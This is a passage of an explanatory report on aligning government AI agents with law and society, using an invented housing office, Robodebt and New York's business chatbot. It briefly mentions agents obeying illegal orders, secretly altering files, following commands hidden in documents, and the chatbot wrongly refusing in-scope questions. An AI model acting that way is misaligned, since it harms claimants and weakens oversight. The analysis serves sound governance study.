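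Aligning the agent with society would protect those who bear the consequences, such as a family that receives a wrongful demand for repayment, but it is hard to find out what society wants. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal in which society runs the system itself and has complete preferences over everything the system might do. Economists could express those preferences as a social welfare function, a formula that scores each outcome. Society's actual preferences may not even form a ranking. Suppose a third of the public ranks speed first, accuracy second and privacy third. Another third ranks accuracy first, then privacy, then speed, and the rest put privacy first, then speed, then accuracy. Two thirds then prefer speed to accuracy, two thirds accuracy to privacy, and two thirds privacy to speed. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, under a few reasonable conditions, no way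 of combining individual rankings always produces a consistent ranking, except letting one person dictate it.

Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, in which a system must respect the preferences on which society broadly agrees. People may agree that one outcome is worse than two others without agreeing on which of those two is better. Rights are a common way to express this kind of agreement. In the invented office, almost everyone would agree that the agent must not demand money that nobody owes, but people would disagree about whether a late applicant should get one extra week or two. A partial ordering is therefore useful for setting prohibitions but gives little guidance on how the agent should use its discretion. Korinek and Balwit use the word "dictator" for anyone who fills the gaps with their own view of what society wants, and this is a serious risk where no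 democratic process can correct them.

They also ask who should be subject to society's norms. Norms that bind only the operator are enough if the operator obeys them and fully controls the system. Otherwise, they want norms that apply to the AI system directly. This can make some misconduct easier to find, since it is easier to establish whether one algorithm is biased than whether many individual loan officers are.

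### Aligned with the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should loyally serve their principals (the people or bodies they act for) but refuse to break the law for them. The idea comes from the ordinary law of agency, under which human agents keep their own duty to obey the law whatever their principals want, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but not necessarily rights. Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code, but language models can read statutes directly.

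Their main argument is that an elected legislature has a better claim than a developer to choose the constraints on an agent. If the agent needs constraints beyond its principal's wishes, the usual alternative to law is a set of values chosen by the developer. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, after Google had tried to make its images of people more varied. Critics took this as evidence that companies were building their employees' politics into their products, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which models' stated views came closest to the centre left. The proceedings of a 2025 workshop held by the Institute for Law & AI also note that law has practical advantages. It comes from a small set of recognised sources and has established ways to settle disputes about its meaning, whereas ethics has neither.

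*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider field that it calls legal alignment. Besides aligning AI with legal rules, researchers can adapt methods of legal interpretation for situations that no rule covers and borrow legal concepts to address problems of trust and cooperation. A designer has to decide which country's law applies, which areas of law to include, how to interpret them, how much assurance of compliance to require, and how to enforce it.

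A national housing office can easily settle which jurisdiction's law its agent must follow, but not how the agent should interpret that law. Suppose the statute covers "rent" and some tenants must also pay their landlord a heating charge. A literal reading excludes the charge, while a reading based on the statute's purpose may include it. The agent's method of interpretation decides the question for every tenant in the country, so choosing it is a policy decision that someone should make openly.

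Obeying the law is not enough, which is why Kolt and colleagues call it a lower bound. An agent could stay within the statute and still use its discretion meanly in every case. The law itself may be unjust, as with the six-month unemployment condition that shuts out mothers, or it may be uncertain. For uncertain law, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, but note that many rules binding the executive are unlikely to reach a court. They also worry that a single judge could change the conduct of every law-following agent at once, and suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such disputes first.

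### Letting the public set the norms

The law leaves choices open, and the public could help make them. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) ask who has the right to choose an AI system's values when people hold competing views. They recommend methods, such as citizen consultation, that involve the people a technology will significantly affect. They also want designers to consider these questions early, while it is still possible to decide against building the system. Kolt and colleagues find that companies' own specifications, on which most current systems depend, often lack sufficient public input or scrutiny. Researchers have experimented with drawing principles from public deliberation and collecting preferences from demographically diverse groups, but it remains unclear how widely developers will adopt these methods.

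People who live under a rule often know where it goes wrong. Managers at the invented office might not realise that 21 days is too short to get payslips from four employers, but a tenant who works in a different warehouse every month could tell them. Involving the people affected in setting the rules also guards against paternalism. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, but that users and communities should decide what this means for them, and that there should be many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one.

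Letting each town set its own norms suits a chatbot better than an agent that decides benefit claims. If each town decided how lenient its agent should be, two families with identical files could get different results under the same national statute. Consultations also tend to attract people with time and confidence, and a majority may be harsh towards claimants. An office can reduce the skew in who takes part by paying a randomly selected panel of applicants to participate, but no panel can authorise a payment that the statute forbids.

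These limits suggest that the law should set the boundaries and the agency should instruct the agent within them, because the agency has to answer for the results. The public should have most influence over agency policy, such as deadlines and the reasons that excuse a late application. This arrangement works only if the agency stays within the law.

### When an agent should refuse its own ministry

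Officials can refuse an illegal order, and they risk punishment if they obey it. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals but not constrained by law. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note so that a disrespectful prisoner goes without medicine and suffers permanent damage to his eyesight. Under US federal law, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because it is not a legal person, and the state might be immune.

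In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want proof that AI agents obey the law before they are deployed, because penalties after the event are so weak in government. Congress could fund government agents only if they pass a specified test of this. The requirement would apply to the most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, but perhaps not to harmless work such as designing leaflets for national parks.

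However, an agent that can refuse orders could misread a statute and block a lawful policy in a million cases, which would in effect give the company that trained it a veto over an elected government. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute requiring agents to refuse unlawful orders would intrude on that authority.

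A workable rule would depend on how clearly an instruction breaks the law. If the statute plainly forbids an action, or a court has already ruled against it, the invented office's agent should not carry it out, and should report the instruction to the office's lawyers and to a body outside the ministry. If competent lawyers could disagree, the agent should hold back any decision that would harm applicants until a named lawyer has given a written opinion. If the instruction is lawful but harsh, the agent should follow it, because policy should be set by people whom voters can remove. When the agent refuses, it should do no more than decline the action and report the matter, because an agent that secretly altered files to frustrate a minister would be as dangerous as one that obeyed illegal orders.

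The same rule requires the agent to be politically neutral. If a new government lawfully cuts the allowance, the agent must apply the cut as faithfully as it applied the last increase, whatever political leanings the model acquired in training. If the ministry asks the agent before an election to write letters reminding tenants which party raised the allowance, the agent should decline, because that would be campaigning for a party.

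Selective enforcement is harder to catch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that agents at the US tax authority could choose political opponents for audits without leaving a record of a conscious decision. Suppose the ministry orders income checks in ten districts that all voted for the opposition. Each check may be lawful, and an agent that handles one file at a time has no reason to refuse. The office would need to publish its criteria for selecting files so that outsiders could notice the pattern.

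### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody refuses. The Department of Human Services devised it, the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and a pilot began that year. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme, its purpose was to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It was a process that relied heavily on a simple calculation called income averaging, not an AI agent.

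The tax office knew how much people had earned over a year, but their benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared the result with the income people had reported. In a simplified example, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the person appears to have received A$400 too much in each fortnight on benefit. The false debt is 13 × A$400 = A$5,200, although the person reported everything correctly.

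A second person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for 13 of them and falsely reported no income. This person does owe A$5,200. Both people earned A$26,000 over the year, so no calculation from that figure alone can tell them apart. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and a better computer would have produced the same false debt for the first person.

The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023. It found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The New Daily (2023) reported that the inquiry heard officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. The legal magazine LSJ quotes the report's description of families who received debt notices at Christmas and its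 reference to an account of a young man's suicide. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) says the report also made damning comments about the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two bodies that citizens might have expected to step in.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. After the Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, the government agreed in 2020 to a settlement that The New Daily puts at A$1.2 billion, including refunds, cancelled debts and compensation.

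A further settlement, the largest in any Australian class action, was approved in June 2026. It brought the total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that in September the government was preparing legislation to exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and from income tests for benefits. Without the exemption from income tests, compensation for wrongful welfare debts could have reduced the victims' current benefits.

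An agent aligned only with the department would have raised the same debts, probably faster and with more persuasive letters. Broad social agreement would not necessarily have stopped the scheme. Almost everyone opposes collecting money that people do not owe, but the government presented it as recovering overpayments, which many people support. Consulting recipients would have been more useful, because anyone with casual or seasonal work could have explained why averaging fails.

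A law-following agent should have refused to use averaging if it had read the statute for itself. But if it had been told to accept the department's view of the law, it would have gone ahead, because the department was acting as if averaging were lawful. So a ministry should not have the final say on whether its own instructions are legal. A legal opinion that permits an agent to proceed should come from a lawyer who is independent of the programme and signs it by name.

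The problem continues. In October 2026, Australia's welfare agency resumed cancelling payments as a penalty, although welfare groups had warned that legal concerns remained unresolved, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

### A norm specification for the housing office

A norm specification states in writing what an agent must do, may do, must not do and must pass to a person. The table gives a short one for the invented office. It names the source of each norm so that staff can see who can change that norm and which norm prevails in a conflict. It assumes that the statute authorises automatic grants and bases the allowance on monthly income.

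| | Norm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Accept every application, even if a refusal seems likely | Statute |
| Must | Use the actual income for each month, from a register or a document | Statute |
| Must | Invite the applicant to comment before an official decides against them | Administrative law |
| Must | Send two reminders and allow 21 days for a missing document | Agency policy |
| May | Grant an allowance when registers confirm every condition | Statute |
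| May | Extend the 21 days once, by a week, if the applicant asks | Agency policy |
| May | Write in the language that the applicant chooses | The citizen's request |
| Must not | Refuse, reduce or stop an allowance, or demand repayment | Agency policy |
| Must not | Estimate a month's income from an annual total | Statute |
| Must not | Let religion, ethnicity or political opinion affect a case, directly or through the applicant's district | Constitution |
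| Pass to a person | Any late application that gives a reason | Statute |
| Pass to a person | Any difference between declared and registered income that the applicant has not resolved | Administrative law |
| Pass to a person | Any file that the agent would otherwise close, and any sign of eviction or danger to health | Agency policy |
| Pass to a person | Any conflict between norms of equal rank, and any instruction that may be unlawful | Administrative law |

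Suppose an applicant is missing one payslip and writes on Tuesday that the landlord will evict the family on Friday. The agent must not grant the allowance, because the registers do not confirm every condition, but it must not refuse it either. Waiting 21 days would follow the policy on documents, but the family could lose its home. Because the applicant mentioned eviction, the file goes to an official, who can phone the employer that afternoon.

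The office also has to control changes to the specification. The head of the office should sign and publish each version, and could ask a panel of applicants and tenants' advisers to comment on the norms that come from agency policy. The head can change those norms without anyone else's permission, but can't change the ones that come from statute. If the ministry wanted the agent to average annual incomes, it would first have to ask the legislature to change the law, in public, where opponents would have a chance to check the arithmetic.

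## Building the norms into the agent

A norm specification has no effect until someone builds each norm into the system. The system has seven layers where a norm can go, from the training of the underlying model to a rule that sends a case file to an official, and each layer fails in a different way.

One claim in the invented housing office comes from a cleaner with two children. She already receives the allowance, which runs out on 30 June unless the office renews it. The income limit is 2,400 euros a month. The tax register shows that she earned 2,430 euros in May, and she writes that she took extra shifts to pay for her father's funeral. The statute also lets the office pay above the limit in cases of "exceptional hardship". Her claim therefore involves the limit, the hardship clause and the rule that the agent may not stop a payment.

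| Layer | What goes in | What it changes in the cleaner's claim | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's training | People's ratings of answers, written principles | The agent answers politely and tries to help | The developer |
| Agency's training | Past files, manuals, model letters | The agent recognises her payslips and uses the office's terms | The agency, usually with its vendor |
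| Standing instructions | The norm specification in plain language | The agent asks whether the extra pay was a one-off | The agency |
| Retrieval | Current statutes and guidance | The agent has the hardship clause in front of it | Whoever maintains the collection of documents |
| Executable rules | The income limit and the formula | The calculator finds that 2,430 exceeds 2,400 | The agency's lawyers and programmers |
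| Permissions | The tools and data that the agent can use | The agent cannot end her payments | System administrators and the owners of the registers |
| Hand-over | The conditions for passing on a file | An official decides whether this is hardship | The head of the office |

### Training the model

Developers shape a model's conduct mainly through human feedback and written principles. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. With written principles, the developer has a model criticise and revise its own answers against a list of rules, then trains it on the revised answers. Written principles are an example of what Zeng and colleagues call the top-down approach, which starts from an explicit ethical framework. The bottom-up approach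 learns values from human behaviour, so nobody has to spell them out, but it can absorb biases in the data. Zeng and colleagues favour the top-down approach because it is more transparent and makes the system easier to control.

Either way, the model acquires tendencies rather than firm rules. It will probably answer the cleaner kindly, but the people who rated its answers had never seen the housing statute. It may even be too kind and tell her she is sure to qualify. Training can also make answers differ in ways that nobody intended. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that answers vary with how the user writes. Its test questions covered legal rights and eligibility for 50 US government benefits. An office can choose a different model, but it cannot correct such a tendency at its source.

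The office can train the model further on its own files, as Ukraine did with government material for Diia.AI. The agent then learns the office's forms and usual phrases, but also its mistakes. If caseworkers have rarely accepted a funeral as hardship, the agent will tend to propose refusals in such cases, even if the caseworkers were wrong. The office also can't directly delete a repealed rule from the trained model. Further training is therefore better suited to teaching style and vocabulary than law.

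### Standing instructions

Standing instructions are the text that the model receives at the start of every case. The office can change them in minutes and anyone can read them, so they can hold most of the norm specification. However, the model interprets the text again in each case and sometimes overlooks part of it.

Researchers often measure this with τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow a company's written policy. A strict score counts only the tasks that an agent completes correctly in all four attempts. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass only 41 per cent of tasks on this measure. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a second model that reads the same conversation, checks it against the policy and sends the agent corrections. On the airline tasks, this raised the score by 6 to 12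 percentage points for three models.

A later design by the same researchers, *PolicyGuide* (2026), turns the policy into a map of steps and shows the agent which comes next. With GPT-5.4, it raised the average score across airline, retail and telecoms tasks from 42 to 62 per cent. The gain was largest in telecoms (19 to 61 per cent), where the procedures have the most fixed steps. A housing office's reminders and deadlines have a similar structure, so the method should suit them. The agent still failed at least one of four attempts on 38 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.4 has since had several successors. Some of the failures may also be due to the policy's wording, since *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that problems caused by ambiguous wording can be mistaken for an agent's errors.

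Rewriting the instructions can also replace one kind of error with another. Suppose the housing statute denies the allowance to families above the income limit unless a child in the home is disabled, but that exception doesn't apply if the family has more than 20,000 euros in savings. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on nested exceptions like this one. On an invented statute about certifying spacecraft, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly in March 2026, and all seven errors were wrongful refusals. When the team added an instruction to consider each exemption independently, wrongful refusals fell to four, but wrongful approvals rose from none to 20, and accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent.

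### Retrieving current law

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that seem relevant, so the agent can use law that is newer than its training. Retrieval fails if the search misses the right passage, for example because the cleaner writes about a funeral and the guidance mentions only "unavoidable expenses". It also fails if the collection still contains last year's guidance, or if the model doesn't use the passages it is given.

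The largest recent test on benefit rules is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which has 459 scenarios about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and scoring guides validated by policy experts. In a June 2026 study, models scored 28 per cent on average when they had to answer at once from memory. Web search raised this only to 33 per cent, while letting models ask follow-up questions raised it to 53 per cent. With both, they scored 58 per cent. By 12 October, the best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 77 per cent with both search and follow-up questions, but it took about half an hour per question.

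The big gain from conversation suggests that many wrong answers came from missing facts about the person rather than gaps in legal knowledge. Instructing an agent to ask the cleaner whether her extra pay was a one-off may therefore improve its answers more than a better search engine would. The models did worst on local offices' procedures, recent changes in the law, and questions that combine several rules. Vals AI says this is partly because authorities often do not publish local rules in a form that AI systems can use. A housing office could give its own agent the internal manuals, so that agent could score higher than these general-purpose models.

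### Exact rules in code

The income limit needs no interpretation, so the office can put it in a program that compares two numbers. This practice is called rules as code, which the OECD defines as an official version of rules in a form that computers can process. It goes back to 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated the British Nationality Act into a logic program. Such a program always produces the same result from the same facts, and staff can test it with incomes of 2,399, 2,400 and 2,401 euros.

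An agent can read the documents, extract the facts and pass them to such a program, which applies the law. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this on 100 invented tax cases under nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. An answer counted as right only if it was correct to the nearest dollar. In the hand-coded setting, people had already translated the statutes into code, and the model received five similar cases with their solutions.

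| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading the statutes | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, translating the statutes into code itself | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, with hand-coded statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, reading the statutes | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, translating the statutes into code itself | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1, with hand-coded statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 |

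With hand-coded law, the weaker model did as well as the stronger one. A weaker, cheaper model may therefore be enough for an office with good code, although some of the gain may come from the solved examples. Asking the model to write the code during each case was much less successful. The hand-coded rules solve all 100 cases when people also code the facts, so the eight wrong answers given when the model translated the facts for those rules must come from its translation. In the cleaner's case, the program will compare 2,430 with 2,400 correctly, but the agent might enter May's overtime as June's income.

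Simpson and colleagues report that their rule engine answered all 225 of their scenarios correctly, but the score is less impressive because the correct answers came from the same formal rules that the engine executes. Their company, Aethis, is piloting the engine in UK immigration cases. A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. The engine beat each of three models there, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks. On 20 especially hard insurance cases, however, GPT-5.4 matched it. The lasting advantage of code is that it stays the same until someone changes it.

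Models have become better at applying complicated rules. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models at the time got less than a third of simplified US tax returns right. In Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a different test with 55 invented returns for 2025, Claude Opus 5.5 got every scored field right in 64 per cent of returns. Its errors were mostly in a few areas, such as medical deductions. The TaxLab researchers calculated the correct returns with 3,142 coded rules, each tied to an official source and checked by an accountant, which suggests that coding a large body of law is feasible.

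Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments, begun in 2024, in using AI models to turn food-assistance and health-insurance rules from seven US states into code. The models could help, but complex rules still needed outside knowledge and human checking. Newer models should need less correction, but the office should still have a lawyer approve each rule.

Coded law can also be used to check the explanations in decision letters. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) had a model translate California's food-assistance rules into logic, then checked the explanations that counties had given in 50 appeal cases. When an explanation contradicted the rules, the program identified the provision it contradicted. Such a contradiction shows that the explanation is inadequate, but not necessarily that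 the decision was wrong.

"Exceptional hardship" is unsuitable for code because the legislature left its meaning open, as it did with "good reason" for late applications. The program should therefore return "above the limit, hardship not yet considered" rather than "refuse". In New York, for example, the city comptroller wanted the online childcare application to check children's ages and family income, because 46 per cent of 140,760 applications had turned out to be ineligible. The city's technology office objected that state law left eligibility decisions to the social services agencies, and that both limits had exceptions, such as for special needs or homelessness. The comptroller replied that the check could warn applicants and mention the exceptions without blocking anyone (New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025)). That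 is a sensible compromise, though a badly worded warning could still put off families who qualify.

### Permissions and Singapore's framework

The ban on stopping payments should not depend on what the model reads or concludes. If the office puts the ban in the standing instructions, the agent will usually comply, but it might misread a file or obey a command hidden in a document. If the agent's account in the payment system has no command for stopping a payment, the agent cannot stop one directly even if it makes either error.

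The office still has to check whether the agent could stop a payment indirectly. If the agent can enter a new income in the register, the payment program may then end the allowance. In the cleaner's case, the payments run out on 30 June, so the agent could stop them by doing nothing. The payment system should therefore continue them until an official has decided, if the statute allows this. Permissions can also limit which data the agent can see. An agent that cannot open the field for religion cannot use it directly, although a name or a district may still reveal a person's religion.

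Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information calls for limits of this kind in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The first of the framework's four parts tells organisations to assess and bound an agent's risks before they deploy it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the risk depends on how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether its actions are reversible, and how complex the task is. The power to update a database or make a payment is a particular concern.

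These factors are most useful when an office applies them to each tool separately. A tool that reads the income register exposes sensitive data but changes nothing, so the office should restrict it to the applicant's own record. A tool that orders payments needs little data, but the money may be hard to recover, so the office could cap each order at one month's allowance. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others.

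### Handing a case to a person

Some conditions for handing a case to an official can be coded into the workflow software. For example, the software can pass on the cleaner's file because her income is above the limit and she has sent a letter, regardless of what the agent makes of the letter. Other conditions, such as a threat of eviction, depend on the agent noticing them. If it doesn't, nobody else will know that the file needed attention.

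An office may also want the agent to hand over cases that it is likely to get wrong. One way is for the agent to solve each case twice and give an answer only if the results agree. Jurayj and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1. When it used the hand-coded statutes both times, it gave 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and handed over 14 cases. When it used the hand-coded statutes once and the plain text once, it gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones, but handed over 53 cases. At that rate, an office with a million cases would have to leave 530,000 to officials. With only 47 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

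Two different methods probably worked better because they are less likely to share an error. Repeating one method does not catch a mistake it makes every time. When Simpson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten more attempts at each of the seven spacecraft cases it had got wrong, it failed all 70. Two attempts by the same method would have agreed, and the office would have sent out a wrongful refusal.

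### When the law changes overnight

Suppose parliament raises the income limit from 2,400 to 2,500 euros, effective 1 July. The developer's model may still give the old figure after that date, and the office's own training has reinforced it with thousands of old files. The permissions need no change, but the standing instructions are wrong until someone edits them. Retrieval finds the new figure only if staff have added the new statute, and it may return both figures if the old statute is still there.

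The office should add the new limit to the code without deleting the old one. The program needs a list of limits with their starting dates, and must apply the one in force in the month the person earned the income. The cleaner's 2,430 euros in May are above the limit even if the office decides her claim in July, but the same income in July would be below it. If the program used the decision date instead, the result would depend on how quickly the office decided the claim.

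The layers can also contradict each other. The program might correctly grant an allowance on an income of 2,450 euros in July, while the agent writes in the letter that the limit is 2,400. To prevent this, the office should keep the figure only in the code and have the agent copy it from the program's output. Old software can make even a simple change difficult, and one US state practitioner told Digital Government Hub that updating such systems was "a scramble". If a court strikes down the limit, there is no new number to enter, so the office would have to suspend the automatic grants that depend on it and pass those files to officials.

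An agent's decisions can also change while the law stays the same. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the insurance cases in *Confidently Wrong* rose from 96.6 to 100 per cent with the same prompt and model name. A supplier could also make a model worse without changing its name or telling the office.

### Which layer failed in New York

New York City's business chatbot, launched in autumn 2023, shows how hard it can be to locate the cause of a failure. It wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, and it suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal rent vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, which a city law of 2020 forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage (The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026)). THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom, reported that a notice on the chatbot's page told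 users to double-check its answers against the links provided, which implies that it relied on retrieval. If it did use retrieval, either the search missed the right pages or the model did not follow them, and only a log of the retrieved passages could show which. For the minimum wage, the city could have stored the figure in a table instead of relying on a search or a model.

The limits on what the chatbot would discuss also seem to have blocked questions it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller reports that it refused questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance on the grounds that it covered only "New York City government topics", although all three are city government topics. When auditors repeated a question about business rubbish, they got a detailed answer. The chatbot could not help someone who asked for a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old",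 but it could when they wrote "5 year old kid". People who speak English as a second language would be more likely to get no help.

The city also warned users not to treat the answers as legal advice. These warnings were no substitute for a hand-over, since they left the checking to people who were asking because they did not know the rules. Restricting the chatbot's tools would not have helped either, because the harm came from advice people might follow.

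The technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate. The comptroller calculated that the rates for August 2025 would have been between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent if the office had divided by the number of questions asked. Of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August, 50 were dissatisfied, although people with complaints may be more likely to leave a rating. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that the city had kept the chatbot online after the first reports of illegal advice. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

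### Agents from several departments

A claim may involve more than one agent. The tax authority's agent might supply the cleaner's income, the employment service's agent might report her extra shifts, and a treasury agent might make the payments. Zeng and colleagues warn that agents in such systems can have conflicting values and goals, and that unclear boundaries between tasks can make it hard to tell who is accountable. New behaviour may also emerge even when designers have fixed the rules for how agents interact.

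Agents' goals can conflict even if each agent does what its own department wants. The tax authority may want its agent to report any possible income quickly, while the housing office needs figures certain enough to base decisions on. If the tax agent sends a provisional figure and the housing agent treats it as final, the cleaner loses out even though neither agent has disobeyed. The departments would have to agree on a shared norm, such as counting only confirmed income in benefit decisions.

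Agents can also lose context when they pass on a case. The tax agent may report 2,430 euros without mentioning that the employer has asked to correct the figure. If five agents handle a file in turn and each passes on everything relevant 98 per cent of the time, about one file in ten arrives incomplete. Sending the original documents along with each summary would let the next agent, or an official, recover what is missing.

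Authority is the hardest problem. Suppose the employment service's agent writes to the housing agent, "Suspend this allowance." The housing agent should treat that message as information rather than an order, as it would a request in an applicant's letter, because the employment service has no legal power over housing allowances. The housing agent does not have permission to stop a payment itself, but it might ask the treasury's agent, which does. The treasury's system should therefore reject any order to stop an allowance unless a named housing official has approved it.

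## What it would take to guarantee alignment in advance

Permissions can rule out particular actions, but most of the other layers only make an agent more likely to behave well. A mathematical proof that the whole agent will serve the public would be much stronger. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, work out what such a proof would require for an agent that sets tax rates and public spending, rather than one that handles individual claims. They argue that good behaviour in tests isn't enough for such an agent, because the harm from one bad decision could outweigh all the benefits of using it.

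### Turning welfare into a number

A utility is a number that measures how satisfied a person would be with a given state of society. A welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a family of welfare functions called power means, written W_q. To calculate one, the agent raises each utility to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. At q = 1, this is the ordinary average. Low utilities count for more as q falls, and as q goes to minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts.

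Suppose the invented housing office can spend its budget in two ways, and three tenants rate the results between 0 and 1.

| Welfare function | Plan A: 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | Plan B: 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean (q = 0) | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Harmonic mean (q = −1) | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Worst-off person (q → −∞) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The average ranks plan A higher, although that plan leaves one tenant at 0.1. The other three functions rank plan B higher. Someone therefore has to choose q, which is a political choice, before anyone can say whether an agent is aligned.

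### What counts as an aligned policy

A decision also affects later years, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer model government as a *social Markov decision process*. At each step, society is in a state that includes every person's circumstances. The agent takes an action, and society moves to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent's reward is society's welfare in the new state.

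A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9 and each step is a year, a reward loses a tenth of its value for every year of delay. With utilities between 0 and 1, total discounted welfare lies between 0 and 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

A policy here is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an agent aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected discounted welfare. Since no real agent could do this, they also define a *probably approximately aligned* policy. From any state, such a policy must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the highest expected welfare that any policy could achieve. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, for example, the agent must have at least a 95 per cent chance of coming within one point of that maximum on the ten-point scale.

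### How accurate a model of society must be

An agent can't try out every policy on a real country, so it needs a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from reality. This is the average of ln(p/p̂) over what really happens, where p is an outcome's true probability and p̂ is the model's. It is measured in nats and is zero for a perfect model.

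They prove that a computable, probably approximately aligned policy exists if the divergence is below

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

for every state and every action, where ΔW is the range of total welfare. For utilities between 0 and 1, q = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the range is 10. The limit is then 0.1⁴ / (8 × 10²) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

To be that accurate, the model has to put an event with a true probability of 50 per cent between 49.975 and 50.025 per cent. Estimating a probability that precisely takes about four million comparable cases, or four years of the invented office's decisions, and this would cover only one yes-or-no outcome of one action in one state. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

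Present AI models are far less accurate than this, even at predicting survey answers. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim et al., 2026) tested how well 16 language models could predict populations' answers to survey questions without search tools. On 961 questions from older surveys, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was about as accurate as a poll of 23 random people. Its mean squared error of 0.028 implies an average divergence of at least 0.014 nats, more than 100,000 times the limit. Predicting opinions differs from predicting a policy's effects, but the effects of a tax reform ten years from now are surely harder to predict than the answers to a poll.

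Meeting the limit is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent with a worse model might still do well. The limit is also very cautious. If ε is 10, every policy qualifies because none can fall more than 10 points short on a ten-point scale, yet the formula still requires a divergence below 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ nats. A better proof might therefore relax the limit considerably. Giving more weight to the future tightens it. If γ rises to 0.99 and ε stays at a tenth of the range, the limit becomes 10,000 times tighter.

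### How many people the agent must ask

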